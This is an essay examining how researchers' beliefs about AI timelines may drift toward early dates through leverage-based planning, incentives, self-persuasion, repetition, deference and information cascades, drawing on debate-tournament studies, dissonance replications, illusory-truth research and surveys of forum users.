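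Ord still wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge more against early dates, because the world is least prepared for them. Hedging here means giving early dates somewhat more effort than their probability alone warrants. He thinks people who already work on AI risk hedge strongly, and he is concerned that they may have gone further and started betting that AI will come early. In the earlier example, the team that gives early arrival a 20% chance and 56% of its effort is hedging. It would be betting if it gave early arrival nearly all its effort. Ord says he isn't sure which description fits the field, because it is hard to know what everyone is working on.

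He illustrates the loss with his own work. He used to think it was too late to write another book, which would take about five years to have much effect. But he gives transformative AI only about a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time, so the book would keep 80% of its value. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have much effect, it will still be her best option about half the time once she accounts for AI timelines. Founding an organisation or a new research field can take as long, and people who postpone such projects until they know that AI will arrive late will have lost years of growth.

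Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *What if the timelines are correct?* (2025) that he was increasingly afraid powerful AI would arrive at the end of 2026 or in 2027. He had so far recommended measures that would help whenever it arrived, such as independent testing organisations, better government monitoring of the economy and stronger security at AI companies. He thought these measures would almost certainly not be enough if it arrived that soon.

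The stronger measures Clark considered would do harm if the date was wrong. Extreme security would make AI companies unpleasant to work in and slow them down, and they might later abandon it. Requiring outsiders to test new models could provoke a backlash like the one in 2024 over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Dramatic warnings about a particular misuse might win policymakers' attention, but if the misuse never came, people would ignore the next warning. Clark left the question open, but he was taking these measures more seriously than before.

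Such measures resemble the earlier crash programme, where a drift from 20% to 43% would have reversed the decision. Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, argues in *Enough about AI timelines* (2025) that an intervention which depends on every small change in the forecasts is probably too fragile to be worth working on. But her preference for robust plans doesn't solve Clark's problem, which was that the robust measures might not be strong enough.

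### Greenblatt's separate probabilities

Arguing that early dates deserve extra weight doesn't require changing their probability, and Greenblatt keeps the two separate. He explains why he thinks early dates have more leverage, then separately estimates perhaps a 25% chance that AI research and development will be fully automated within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. Readers can use these percentages even if they reject everything he says about leverage, or put lower ones into the same argument if they find his too high.

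He usually states something close to his independent impression, the credence he reaches before deferring to anyone, so that people don't copy opinions he had partly copied from others. His all-things-considered view, which takes other people's beliefs into account, is a little more spread out and has a later median. This shows that drift is not an inherent part of the argument, but it can't rule out that his years of work on AI risk have affected his credences.

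With credences like these, he needs only a small advantage in leverage to reach his conclusion. If early arrival has a 50% chance, any advantage gives it more than half the decision weight. Ord gives transformative AI within five years a one in five chance, and at those odds early work would need more than four times the leverage to get more than half the weight. The two forecasts are for different milestones, since AI might automate AI research before it doubled the speed of science overall. Even so, much of the two men's disagreement about what people should work on may come from their forecasts.

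### How extra weight could become extra probability

People who accept the leverage argument have a reason to talk about early dates more than the dates' likelihood alone would justify. Ord observes that those who worry about existential risk, like those who promote AI, often say that the world could be transformed in a few years. They say this because it would matter enormously and has a decent chance of happening. More conservative speakers say that ten or twenty years is likelier. Ord agrees with both statements, but a listener may mistake them for competing forecasts.

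Suppose a hundred researchers each give early arrival a 20% chance but, following their decision weights, devote 56% of their talks to it. A student who judged its probability by how often she heard about it would settle on 56%, although no speaker believed that figure or said anything false. Ord has the impression that pleas for work on very short timelines are much more common than pleas for work on long ones, but he gives no count. Elmore thinks a good timeline estimate can be worth making both to guide one's own work and for outreach. Someone who uses the same estimate for both has a reason besides accuracy to care what it is.

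Greenblatt also expects people to think better about early dates because they can do so in "near mode", the concrete, detailed way they think about next month. People tend to think about the distant future in vague, idealised terms. Someone preparing for 2028 can ask which company's security staff would have to approve her proposal, whereas someone preparing for 2045 may only be able to refer to "institutions". Greenblatt counts this as an advantage, and it probably does improve the quality of plans. But a future that is easy to picture may also come to seem more likely, an effect psychologists have tested with simpler events.

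Believing in short timelines can also be convenient. In a 2019 discussion, one person complained that people kept answering long-term proposals with "but timelines are short", and suspected that most of them weren't making ten-year plans either, only plans for the next two years. Another commenter wrote that their own focus on short timelines, when it had been unhealthy, was an excuse for not looking at hard problems. These are personal impressions, but if they are typical, some people have a motive to keep believing in an early date after the evidence for it has weakened, because giving it up would mean facing the harder planning they had avoided.

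The discussion was about an essay in which Jessica Taylor called short AI timelines a scam. She argued that predicting near dates attracts money and attention, which pushes people to do it. As a sign of how widespread the effect was, she cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected the "singularity", or runaway technological progress, within ten years. She thought this could mislead people even if no one was consciously lying.

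Her critics replied that most of the people they knew with short timelines worked for non-profits, and that someone could write an equally persuasive essay about bias in favour of long timelines. One said that AI researchers were in fact biased towards long timelines, because this was the dominant view and because researchers who had lived through earlier collapses in funding feared that the field would lose credibility if it made bold predictions. Others defended Taylor. One argued that non-profits and universities have even more reason than businesses to call a new technology dangerous, because people then need their advice. Taylor acknowledged that she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had found the technical arguments for early AI convincing.

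Incentives affect how much a listener should learn from a prediction, but they cannot show when AI will arrive. Suppose early predictions bring in funding, so a forecaster would predict early AI 90% of the time if it was coming and 60% of the time if it wasn't. Hearing the prediction should then multiply a listener's odds of early AI by only 1.5, and a listener who doesn't know about the funding will raise them too much. The forecaster may still be right. Six years after the discussion, one participant wrote that in 2019 they had badly underestimated AI's practical and economic effects, and that the people promoting AI had been right that others underrated it, whatever their incentives. Funding can also add to the selection effect described earlier if it goes to organisations whose staff already expected early AI.

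One commenter used the leverage argument to defend people with short timelines, saying that someone who rationally gives urgent cases more weight in her planning can seem to have distorted timelines. The reply was that people should work out the possible outcomes and their probabilities before weighing how good or bad each one would be. That order keeps leverage out of the first estimate. But people revise their timelines every few months, and by the second or third estimate a researcher may have spent a year or more defending, explaining and picturing the scenario she gave the most weight.

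## Experiments in which arguing, acting or imagining changes belief

Psychologists and economists have asked people to argue for a claim, act against their own opinion or imagine a future event, then measured their beliefs. In most of these experiments the researchers assigned the tasks at random, so selection cannot explain later differences between the groups. But the experiments took minutes or hours, and none of those described here recruited people who forecast AI, so applying the results to such people is an extrapolation.

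### Arguing for an assigned side

A researcher who gives talks about a scenario she considers 20% likely is much like a competitive debater, who has to argue a case she may not believe. At an international tournament, debaters hear a motion, are randomly assigned a side, and have 15 minutes to prepare for a debate of about an hour. They know the assignment is random, so they learn nothing about the merits of a motion from the side they get. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four of these tournaments, on 19 motions.

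The debaters estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true. Each statement, if true, would help one side. For a motion regretting freedom of movement in the EU, one statement was that over 35% of British survey respondents thought Europe's passport-free travel zone had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. The debaters also estimated the probability that the side supporting the motion would win at least half of the debates in other rooms. This measured their confidence in the case rather than in their own speaking. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning a cash prize.

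Before the debaters knew the motion, the two sides gave the same factual answers on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, speakers for the motion rated factual statements that favoured it as 7 percentage points more likely to be true than speakers against it did. They were also 6 points more confident that the motion would win elsewhere. Each gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. The debaters also divided money between two charities, one of which fitted one side of the motion. The two sides' divisions did not clearly differ before the debate, but differed slightly after it.

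The 7-point gap between the sides overstates how far a typical debater seems to have moved. At the two online tournaments, adjudicators, who had no side to argue, answered the same questions. They gave the facts that favoured the motion an average probability of 54.6%, compared with 51.5% from speakers against it and 60.5% from speakers for it. Preparing a case therefore seems to have moved a typical debater by 3 to 6 points, which changes the odds by a factor of 1.1 to 1.3. If arguing for the 2028 scenario had the same effect, it would raise a researcher's estimate from 20% to between 22% and 24%. Reaching 43% would take five to nine such shifts, each added to the last. The tournaments can't show whether shifts add up, because debaters get a new motion and a newly drawn side every round.

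An hour of listening to the other side did not reliably undo the effect. The gap in factual beliefs narrowed from about 7 points to 5 and the gap in confidence widened by about 1, but both changes could be due to chance. The debaters had evidently listened, because the number of arguments they could think of for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5. On the second day of the online tournaments, the debaters answered factual questions about all the motions again, and the gap was still 80% as large as straight after the debates. Schwardmann and colleagues could not follow them for longer.

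The gap in factual beliefs was about 4 points among debaters with more than the median years of experience and 10 among the rest, but the gap in confidence was about 6 points in both groups. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect on either gap. The adjudicators, many of them experienced debaters, predicted the gaps fairly well. They expected about 10 points for factual beliefs and 8 for confidence, and the actual gaps at the online tournaments were about 8 and 7. The bias therefore persists in a community where people know about it, so reading about belief drift may not protect a researcher much.

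One-sided preparation seems to explain part of the effect. Before the debate, debaters had thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues attribute 14% of the shift in factual beliefs and 44% of the shift in confidence to this imbalance. Someone who has spent fifteen minutes looking for reasons on one side should expect to find more reasons for that side and should discount them, but the debaters evidently did not discount them enough. An AI researcher who has prepared thirty talks on how AI research could be automated by 2028 would need to correct for far more one-sided preparation.

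The seven earlier laboratory experiments that Schwardmann and colleagues use for comparison found an average effect of 0.87 standard deviations, against 0.18 across the three measures at the tournaments. They suspect the earlier effects were larger because journals favoured striking results and experimenters picked topics on which people persuade themselves easily. In one of the seven, a 1995 mock trial by Linda Babcock and colleagues, pairs of opponents who learned which side they were on before reading the case disagreed more about a fair settlement than pairs who learned it afterwards. The original effect was about one standard deviation, and an exact replication in 2019 found about half that. If the same holds for AI, a researcher who joins a project on early automation and then reads the literature is more likely to drift towards believing the project's scenario than one who read the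 literature first.

### Acting against one's own view

Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance suggests that the researcher's plans could change her belief even if she never argued for them. According to the theory, people feel uncomfortable when they have acted against what they believe, and one way to remove the discomfort is to change the belief.

In an experiment reported in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959), 71 male students at Stanford spent an hour loading spools onto a tray and turning pegs. The experimenter then paid some of them $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, who was really an assistant, that the tasks had been fun. Later each student told an interviewer how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5. The average was −0.45 among students who had told no lie, −0.05 among those paid $20, and +1.35 among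 those paid $1. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, while students who had lied for $1 could feel better only by deciding that they had more or less told the truth.

Festinger and Carlsmith excluded 11 students, seven of them from the $1 group, which left only 20 in each group. Some of the 11 were suspicious, but others had refused the money or told the assistant that they were being paid. People who find a lie hardest to tell are probably also the least likely to come to believe it, so excluding them could have made the effect look bigger than it was.

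If the theory is right, it matters whether the researcher remembers why she plans around 2028. As long as she has the leverage argument in mind, she is like the students who got $20. If she has forgotten it and knows only that she has spent two years planning around 2028, she is more like those who got $1.

A much larger experiment has since cast doubt on this distinction. For *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,898 people in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They adapted a 1983 experiment that varied how free people felt to refuse, whereas the 1959 experiment varied how much they earned. The 1983 experiment had found a very large effect, 2.4 standard deviations, with 10 students per group. In most of the laboratories in the 2024 study, the task was to write for up to five minutes in favor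 of higher tuition fees, which students generally opposed. The experimenters reminded one group that they could refuse, and simply told a second group to start. A third group, who could also refuse, wrote about other policies the university might look into. The table gives average support for the unpopular policy on a nine-point scale.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, free to refuse | 1.60 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
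| Argued for the policy, told to start | 1.66 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Wrote about other policies, free to refuse | 1.62 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

Not everyone had answered the earlier survey, so the changes do not exactly match the differences between the first two columns.

People who could refuse felt freer, but they ended up no more favourable to the policy than people who had simply received an instruction (a difference of −0.03 standard deviations, opposite to the predicted direction and indistinguishable from zero). Writing the arguments still had an effect. People who had argued for the policy finished 0.26 standard deviations more favourable to it than people who had written about something else, and the difference in how far they had moved was 0.31. This amounts to about half a point on the scale, and most of them were still firmly against the policy.

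Dissonance might still explain the effect that remained, since people who argued against their own view reported more discomfort and inner conflict. But those who felt the most discomfort ended up less favourable to the policy, whereas the theory implies that discomfort drives the change. Vaidis and colleagues also consider a simpler explanation, that people who spend time thinking up reasons find some of them convincing. This fits what happened to the debaters, as well as two experiments from the 1950s by Janis and King, which Festinger and Carlsmith describe. People who improvised a speech against their own opinion changed their minds more than people who heard such a speech or read out a prepared one.

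By this account, a researcher who writes her own case for 2028 should drift further toward believing it than a colleague who only reads it. The replication does not show whether hiring people or setting budgets around 2028 would also change her belief, because nobody in it acted on a claim without writing arguments for it. Older dissonance experiments can't settle the question either. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024), a reply to critics, describes the literature as full of studies too small to detect the effects they were looking for. Sleegers et al. organised the replication, so they are not neutral, but the 1983 experiment is a good example of such a study.

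The best-known story about dissonance outside the laboratory is no longer reliable. In 1954 Dorothy Martin predicted a great flood and told her followers that flying saucers would rescue them. According to *When Prophecy Fails*, the 1956 book by Festinger and two colleagues, her group believed more strongly when the flood didn't come, and looked for converts. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, concluded that Martin took back her prediction, the group broke up and the search for converts stopped. His evidence included periodicals from the time and the members' later lives, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*. Poulomi Saha, a scholar of cults, has objected that he chose selectively from limited evidence, as AlterNet's *How a key psychological concept was undermined once 'UFOs failed to arrive'* reports. Her objection may weaken his conclusions, but it doesn't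 make the original account reliable again. We therefore can't use the case to predict how people would react if they had planned for AI to transform the world by 2028 and it didn't.

### Imagining and explaining an outcome

One advantage Greenblatt gave for early dates was that people can picture them concretely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either that Jimmy Carter had won or that Gerald Ford had. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but they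 did not predict a better win-loss record.

Some of Carroll's students also had to explain how the imagined result came about. They judged it about as likely as those who only imagined it, so he concluded that people judge an event more likely when it comes to mind more easily. His samples were small and the football result was mixed, but other psychologists have often found that explaining a possible outcome makes people more confident in it. Tešić and Hahn, writing about what makes explanations convincing, describe this as a consistent finding.

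Some psychologists propose that a person explaining how something could happen assumes for the moment that it is true and checks how well it fits what she knows. While doing this, they suggest, she frames the problem around that possibility, reads ambiguous evidence in its favour and stops looking for evidence of anything else. Her confidence in it rises, and some of the increase remains after she drops the assumption. If this is right, any task that requires her to treat a claim as true, as planning can, should be enough to raise her confidence in it.

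Accepting a planning premise is a task of this kind. A researcher who assumes full automation by 2028 and works backwards to what must happen in 2027 would be repeating the task every week, without arguing with anyone or feeling any discomfort. The experiments measured the effect of one short exercise, often on a question participants had thought little about. They give no reason to expect the same rise in belief each time from someone who has already thought about early automation for hundreds of hours.

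### Added detail

Working backwards from 2028 also produces a more detailed scenario. A detailed scenario can't be more likely than a vaguer one that includes it, because

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed that people regularly break the conjunction rule, under which two events together can't be more probable than either one alone. In one experiment, some professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. Both groups gave low estimates, but the second group's were higher. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky points out that neither group saw the other's statement, so the first group had no reason to read "suspension"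 as "suspension without an invasion". He then asks readers how many details their favourite futurists add to their predictions.

A more charitable reading is that the invasion reminded the second group of a way for relations to break down that the first group had not considered. If so, the first group's estimate was too low, and the second group had learned something. Similarly, if an AI researcher works out a plausible route to automation by 2028 that she had overlooked, she should somewhat raise her credence that automation will happen by then, and this is not drift.

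The conjunction rule still limits how likely the route itself can be. If it has five steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole route has about a 33% chance. Someone who has spent months making the steps fit together may feel that the route is more likely than that, because each step now seems to lead naturally to the next.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that the conjunction fallacy and several other biases disappear when the question is about frequencies. Collins explains in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* that Gigerenzer wanted experimenters to ask how many cases out of a hundred fit a description, instead of asking for the probability of a single case. Thinking in frequencies may protect a doctor who has seen hundreds of similar patients from these biases. But AI research will be automated at most once, so a forecaster would have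 to invent cases before counting them.

### Considering other outcomes

If people become more confident because they treat one possibility as true and neglect the others, making them think about the others should reduce their confidence. Schwardmann and colleagues cite experiments in which people produced more balanced arguments when explicitly prompted to consider the opposing side. In two other experiments, people became less confident, and less overconfident, when they judged each possible answer separately instead of focusing on one. An AI researcher could do something similar by writing an equally serious account of how automation might not come until 2045, then estimating the probability of each date.

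Asking for too many alternatives could backfire. In a 1991 experiment, people who recalled six times they had been assertive rated themselves as more assertive than people who recalled twelve. Recalling twelve was hard, and the second group seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that they were not very assertive. Someone who struggles to write a tenth story about a late date might similarly decide that a late date is unlikely, although the experiment did not involve forecasts.

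The debates suggest that the effect of encountering alternatives also depends on what a person is doing at the time. Debaters' political views affected their factual beliefs too. Those whose politics fitted the motion gave facts in its favour a probability 4.6 points higher than the others did. After the debate this difference was only 1.4 points, while the gap between the assigned sides had barely narrowed. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that debating kept reinforcing the beliefs that favoured people's assigned side, but not the beliefs that fitted their politics, since many were arguing against their own political views. A researcher may therefore learn more from the case for a late date when she reads it alone than when she has to answer it in front of an audience.

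### From a tournament to a career

An AI researcher knows far more about her subject than a debater does after 15 minutes, but this may protect her from bias less than one would expect. Experience reduced the debaters' bias only on factual statements, which they could have known to be true or false, and did not help them judge which side had the stronger case. Predicting whether AI research will be fully automated by 2028 seems closer to judging which case is stronger, since she has to weigh many uncertain arguments and cannot look up the answer.

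Feedback could help her, but much of what she gets isn't about accuracy. Debaters soon learn how persuasive the adjudicators found them, and weak evidence suggests that those whose beliefs already fitted their assigned side scored slightly higher. If audiences for talks about AI also respond to conviction, a researcher who comes to believe in 2028 will be rewarded for it long before anyone knows whether she was right. Writing down predictions about the next six months would give her earlier feedback on her judgement.

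Debaters at a tournament argue for many different positions, assigned by draw, over a day or two, whereas the researcher argues for the same one for years. Small shifts in her belief might add up over that time, stop once she has heard every argument, or reverse as she discovers what is wrong with the scenario.

She also chose her scenario, whereas the debaters got theirs by random draw. If she chose it partly because she already found it plausible, her work conflicts less with her beliefs, and they have less room to change. But her choice, unlike a random draw, can affect other people's beliefs, because a new colleague may reasonably suppose that an expert would not spend her career on a 2028 scenario unless she thought it likely.

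Schwardmann and colleagues mention two groups whose situation is more like hers. Financial advisers put their own money into poorly performing funds that they earn commission for selling. In the years around the 2007–08 financial crisis, mortgage lenders' sales staff did worse with their own property investments than non-specialists. Both groups had expertise, long exposure and their own money at stake, and they still seem to have believed what they told their customers. But nobody assigned them to their jobs at random, so some may have gone into selling these products because they already believed in them.

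## Repetition and borrowed opinion: the 2022 survey on AI timelines

A researcher can come to expect AI early, without having an argument for it, because her colleagues keep mentioning an early date. How much their views should move her depends on how many of them worked out the date for themselves. Sam Clarke suggested that few people had in an October 2022 forum post, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*. He wrote that it had become fashionable to ask people about their timelines, but that he seldom heard anyone explain how they had reached them. He suspected that people were treating one another's dates as separate pieces of evidence when they were all relying on the same ten or so people, a number he used only as an illustration.

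Deference means moving one's credence towards someone else's because of who they are, not because of their arguments. Clarke did not object to deference itself, since most people have no time to study the question, but he objected to people deferring without saying so. People who think they have more evidence than they do will hold their views too firmly, and a community that keeps hearing the same dates may decide that the matter is more or less settled. He also expected people who talk mainly to each other to converge on a date without good reason. In a footnote he allowed that such groups can be useful, because somebody should be doing serious work on each of several assumptions about timelines. A team that plans around 2028 is one such group, and its members may make better plans but worse forecasts as a result.

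### Whom forum users said they followed

Clarke asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two sites where people worried about AI risk discuss timelines, whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. Ninety-one people answered, and Clarke counted how often each name came up (*Deference on AI timelines*, 2023).

The two most common answers were the respondent's own view and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, on when it might become possible to train transformative AI. Each was at least twice as common as any of the rest. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy came next, each named roughly twice as often as anyone further down. Clarke also tried giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third,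 which changed the order a little but left the same people on top.

He then grouped people whose views rest on similar assumptions or arguments. He put Cotra, Cotra's report, Christiano and Karnofsky in one cluster, Yudkowsky and MIRI in another, and Kokotajlo in a third. Someone who named Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano, in that order, may feel that she has consulted three authorities, although their answers probably share much of the same reasoning.

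So far this fits Clarke's suspicion, but more people named themselves than he had expected. He thought that people with views of their own might have been keener to take part, because having such views is considered cool. A commenter added that even in an anonymous survey people may not like admitting to themselves that they have no views of their own, and suggested that the results showed whom people claim to defer to. One respondent later wrote that they had perhaps been too eager to claim an independent view, when they really had confusion, some disagreements with other people's methods, and intuitions picked up from those around them.

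Clarke was also surprised by the variety of less common names, though he suspected that some of those people defer to the leading ones, in which case the survey would understate deference to the leading names. Respondents gave less weight than he had expected to surveys of AI researchers and to Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts. He concluded that someone who talked to many people about timelines could shift the community's beliefs more than he had thought.

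Anyone could answer the survey, so the 91 respondents may not represent even the users of the two forums. Clarke did not ask how much weight they gave to each person they named, or how much someone must study an argument before a borrowed view becomes their own, and respondents probably used different standards for this. They also answered the month before ChatGPT was released, and the list of trusted forecasters has changed since.

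The more recent *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers 59 people gave in February 2026, before a meeting on existential risk. They gave the year by which they saw an even chance that AI could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median was 2033, and half the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. Respondents weren't asked about deference, so their answers alone can't show whether such close agreement came from 59 separate assessments or from a handful that everyone had read.

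A commenter thought the survey risked an "echo chamber" effect. He said organisers invite people partly because they agree with a cluster of ideas, have them read memos by the people most central to that cluster, then poll them and present the results as what the field's leaders think. His main example was the attendees' view of which risks needed more resources, not their AI timelines. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had largely decided which memos became prominent, and that many people had probably filled in the survey before reading any memos.

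### Hearing a claim again

People also tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, even if they have no reason to trust its source. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino reported it in 1977, after giving college students lists of 60 plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Twenty statements appeared on every list. On a seven-point scale, the students' average rating of those 20 rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, while their ratings of new statements stayed about the same. *That's just like, your opinion, man* quotes one of the false statements, that only technically advanced societies have divorce.

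The usual explanation is that people find a familiar statement easier to take in and treat that ease as a sign of truth. Hassan and Barber (2021) point out in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* that people learn this habit because ease and truth often go together. The habit misleads them when the ease comes only from repetition.

The effect is well established. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (2026) covers 182 studies with 31,184 participants and puts the corrected average effect at 0.37 standard deviations (uncertainty range 0.30 to 0.44). Researchers have found it in people from 5 to 80 years old, and for news headlines, rumours and marketing claims as well as trivia. The average is about twice the shift among the debaters, but most participants in the reviewed studies were rating statements they knew little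 about, which should make their ratings easier to move.

Neither prior knowledge nor prior conviction removes the illusory truth effect. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* cites work by Lisa Fazio and colleagues, who found the effect both for information people already knew and for information they didn't. In the experiments reported in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, people who accepted climate science found sceptical claims somewhat more believable if they had seen them before, but still believed them less than claims that matched their own views. A researcher who doubts that AI research will be automated by 2028 could therefore find the claim a little more believable after hearing it often, and still doubt it.

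Someone who hears about 2028 every week encounters the claim far more often than participants in most experiments, which repeat a statement only once or twice. Hassan and Barber showed people trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. Truth ratings kept rising along a roughly logarithmic curve. The second encounter added the most, and each later one added less, so going from 9 encounters to 27 added only about as much as going from one to three. If the same holds for claims about AI, people who have worked in the field for years have already had most of the effect, and further repetition matters more for newcomers and members of the public hearing the claim for the second time.

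The effect also weakens with time. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, tested 567 people with gaps between the two encounters ranging from none to a month. Repeated statements got an average rating of 4.52 and new ones 4.14. The difference appeared at every gap but was smaller at the longer ones.

None of these experiments asked for the probability of a future event. The nearest evidence concerns opinions, which people also cannot look up. In *That's just like, your opinion, man*, repetition made opinions seem truer when participants had first sorted the statements by topic. When participants had instead sorted them into facts and opinions, repetition did not make the statements they had correctly labelled as opinions seem truer. This suggests that a listener who notes that a date is the speaker's guess may be less affected by repetition than one who notes only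 that the talk was about AI. The result may not apply to forecasts, however, because a forecast, unlike an opinion, will eventually turn out right or wrong.

The effect of repetition also depends on how the claim is worded. A person who often hears that there is a 20% chance of AI research being automated by 2028 may become surer that 20% is the right figure without thinking automation by then is any more likely. The risk that she will come to expect it is greater if speakers drop the number and say only "AI research could be automated by 2028", or if she forgets the number.

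### Copying without adding information

Repetition probably affects a person in much the same way whether she hears a claim ten times from one colleague or once from each of ten. A careful reasoner would treat these cases very differently, because ten people may have ten sets of evidence. But she can still go wrong if the ten have been listening to one another. This can happen in an information cascade, where people copy earlier opinions and stop adding their own information. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch set out the theory in a 1992 economics paper, and Abhijit Banerjee did so in another that year.

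Banerjee imagined a hundred people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants. General opinion very slightly favours restaurant A, but 99 of the hundred have private information that B is better. The one person whose information favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers that the first had information favouring A. That cancels her own information, so she follows general opinion and also picks A. She would have picked A whatever her own information was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same problem, as does everyone after, and all hundred end up in A.

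A simple invented case shows the arithmetic. Suppose AI research will be automated either early or late, with even starting odds. Ten researchers each have a private piece of evidence that is right two times in three, so it doubles the odds of the answer it favours. They announce "early" or "late" in turn. Each hears the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them, and anyone whose odds come out even gives the answer her own evidence favours. The table shows what happens if the first two both say "early".

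| Researcher | Odds for "early" from earlier answers | If her own evidence says early | If her own evidence says late | What she announces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1:1 | 2:1 | 1:2 | What her evidence says |
| 2nd | 2:1 | 4:1 | 1:1 | What her evidence says |
| 3rd | 4:1 | 8:1 | 2:1 | "Early" in either case |
| 4th to 10th | 4:1 | 8:1 | 2:1 | "Early" in either case |

Even if the third researcher's own evidence points to late, the odds still favour early by 2:1, so she is more likely to be right if she agrees with the others. But since she would have said "early" whichever way her evidence pointed, the fourth researcher learns nothing from her answer. The fourth is then in the same position, and so is everyone after that. When all ten have spoken, the public still has only the first two researchers' evidence, which gives odds of 4:1 for early, or 80%.

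A listener who took the ten answers for ten separate findings would double the odds ten times and get 1024:1, or 99.9%. This is double counting, which is different from the cascade. The researchers in the line reason correctly and know how little the later answers mean, while the listener makes the mistake because she doesn't know there was a line.

Cascades can also settle on the wrong answer. If the first two researchers disagree, their answers cancel and the third is in the same position as the first, so a cascade begins only when a pair agrees. Both are right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9, so one cascade in five is wrong, no matter how many researchers follow. If a hundred researchers each reported their own evidence instead, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

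Because a rational cascade rests on so little evidence, it breaks easily. Suppose an eleventh researcher has evidence for "late" of a kind that is right nine times in ten. If she knows that the ten answers together are worth only 4:1 for "early", her odds become 4:9 and she says "late". If she thinks they are worth 1024:1, her odds become about 114:1 for "early" and she dismisses the best evidence anyone has, which is the excessive firmness Clarke feared.

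Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in the laboratory in 1997 with evidence of the same quality. They used two urns of three balls each. One urn held two balls of one kind and one of another, and the other urn held the reverse. Six people took turns privately drawing a ball from the urn in use, putting it back, and announcing which urn they thought it was. Each earned a small payment for a correct guess. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the balance of earlier guesses made one possible, and some settled on the wrong urn. People who departed from the theory often did so because they trusted their own ball over the earlier guesses.

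That shows that people will set aside their own evidence when others have spoken first, at least when they know how good everyone's evidence is and can hear every guess in order. Neither condition holds in discussions of AI timelines. The theory also assumes that people announce a choice rather than their odds. If the third researcher had given her odds, she would have said 8:1 or 2:1, and everyone could have worked out what her own evidence was. People who give percentages should therefore be less prone to strict cascades than people whose colleagues see only which project they joined. But giving a number helps less if they round it to "median 2040" and don't say whose opinions went into it.

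### Borrowed arguments

One commenter on Clarke's post doubted that people can escape all this by changing their minds only in response to arguments. When somebody says that AI is a certain number of years away and gives technical reasons, the listener may believe that the reasons convinced her when they only gave her an excuse to defer to the speaker. The arguments she hears are also selected. The speaker may not have mentioned the counterarguments, and she may have met the speaker because she went looking for someone who expects AI soon.

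Clarke replied to a similar point by defending the usual distinction. Someone who hears an argument, finds it persuasive and adopts it has not deferred, and nobody has to form an independent impression in isolation. The point and Clarke's reply can both be right. If ten people hear the same argument about computing power and each judges it sound, they haven't deferred to anyone, but their ten opinions still depend on one argument. If it has a flaw that none of them is equipped to find, they will all make the same mistake. A listener who wants to know how much the ten opinions are worth therefore needs to know whether they rest on independent evidence.

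Neither problem necessarily favours early dates. Kokotajlo has argued that cascades made timelines longer on average. When he polled readers of one of his posts, they gave earlier dates for AI in their independent views than after considering everyone else's. He also thought that people who expected AI within 15 years often kept quiet in public, partly because they feared their reasons could help someone build it. He called both observations weak evidence. They date from when a 20-year forecast could still be considered short, and early dates have become far more respectable since. Deference to the prevailing view would shorten timelines if that view came to favour early dates.

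### A plan taken for a belief

People who copy their colleagues' apparent beliefs could come to expect early dates, even if everyone who argued for working on those dates kept their own credences unchanged. Suppose a newcomer gives full automation of AI research by 2028 a 20% chance, or odds of 1:4. She finds that three senior colleagues have built their work around that date. She assumes that people usually plan for what they expect, so she treats each plan as twice as likely if automation arrives by 2028 as if it doesn't. Her odds double three times, to 8:4, and her credence rises to 67%.

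All three colleagues may have given 2028 the same 20% probability and planned around it because of its leverage. In that case, they would have made the same plans whether or not they had seen any sign of early automation, so their plans are not evidence about the date, and the newcomer should have stayed at 20%. If she now tells other people that 2028 is likely, the next newcomer will count four opinions.

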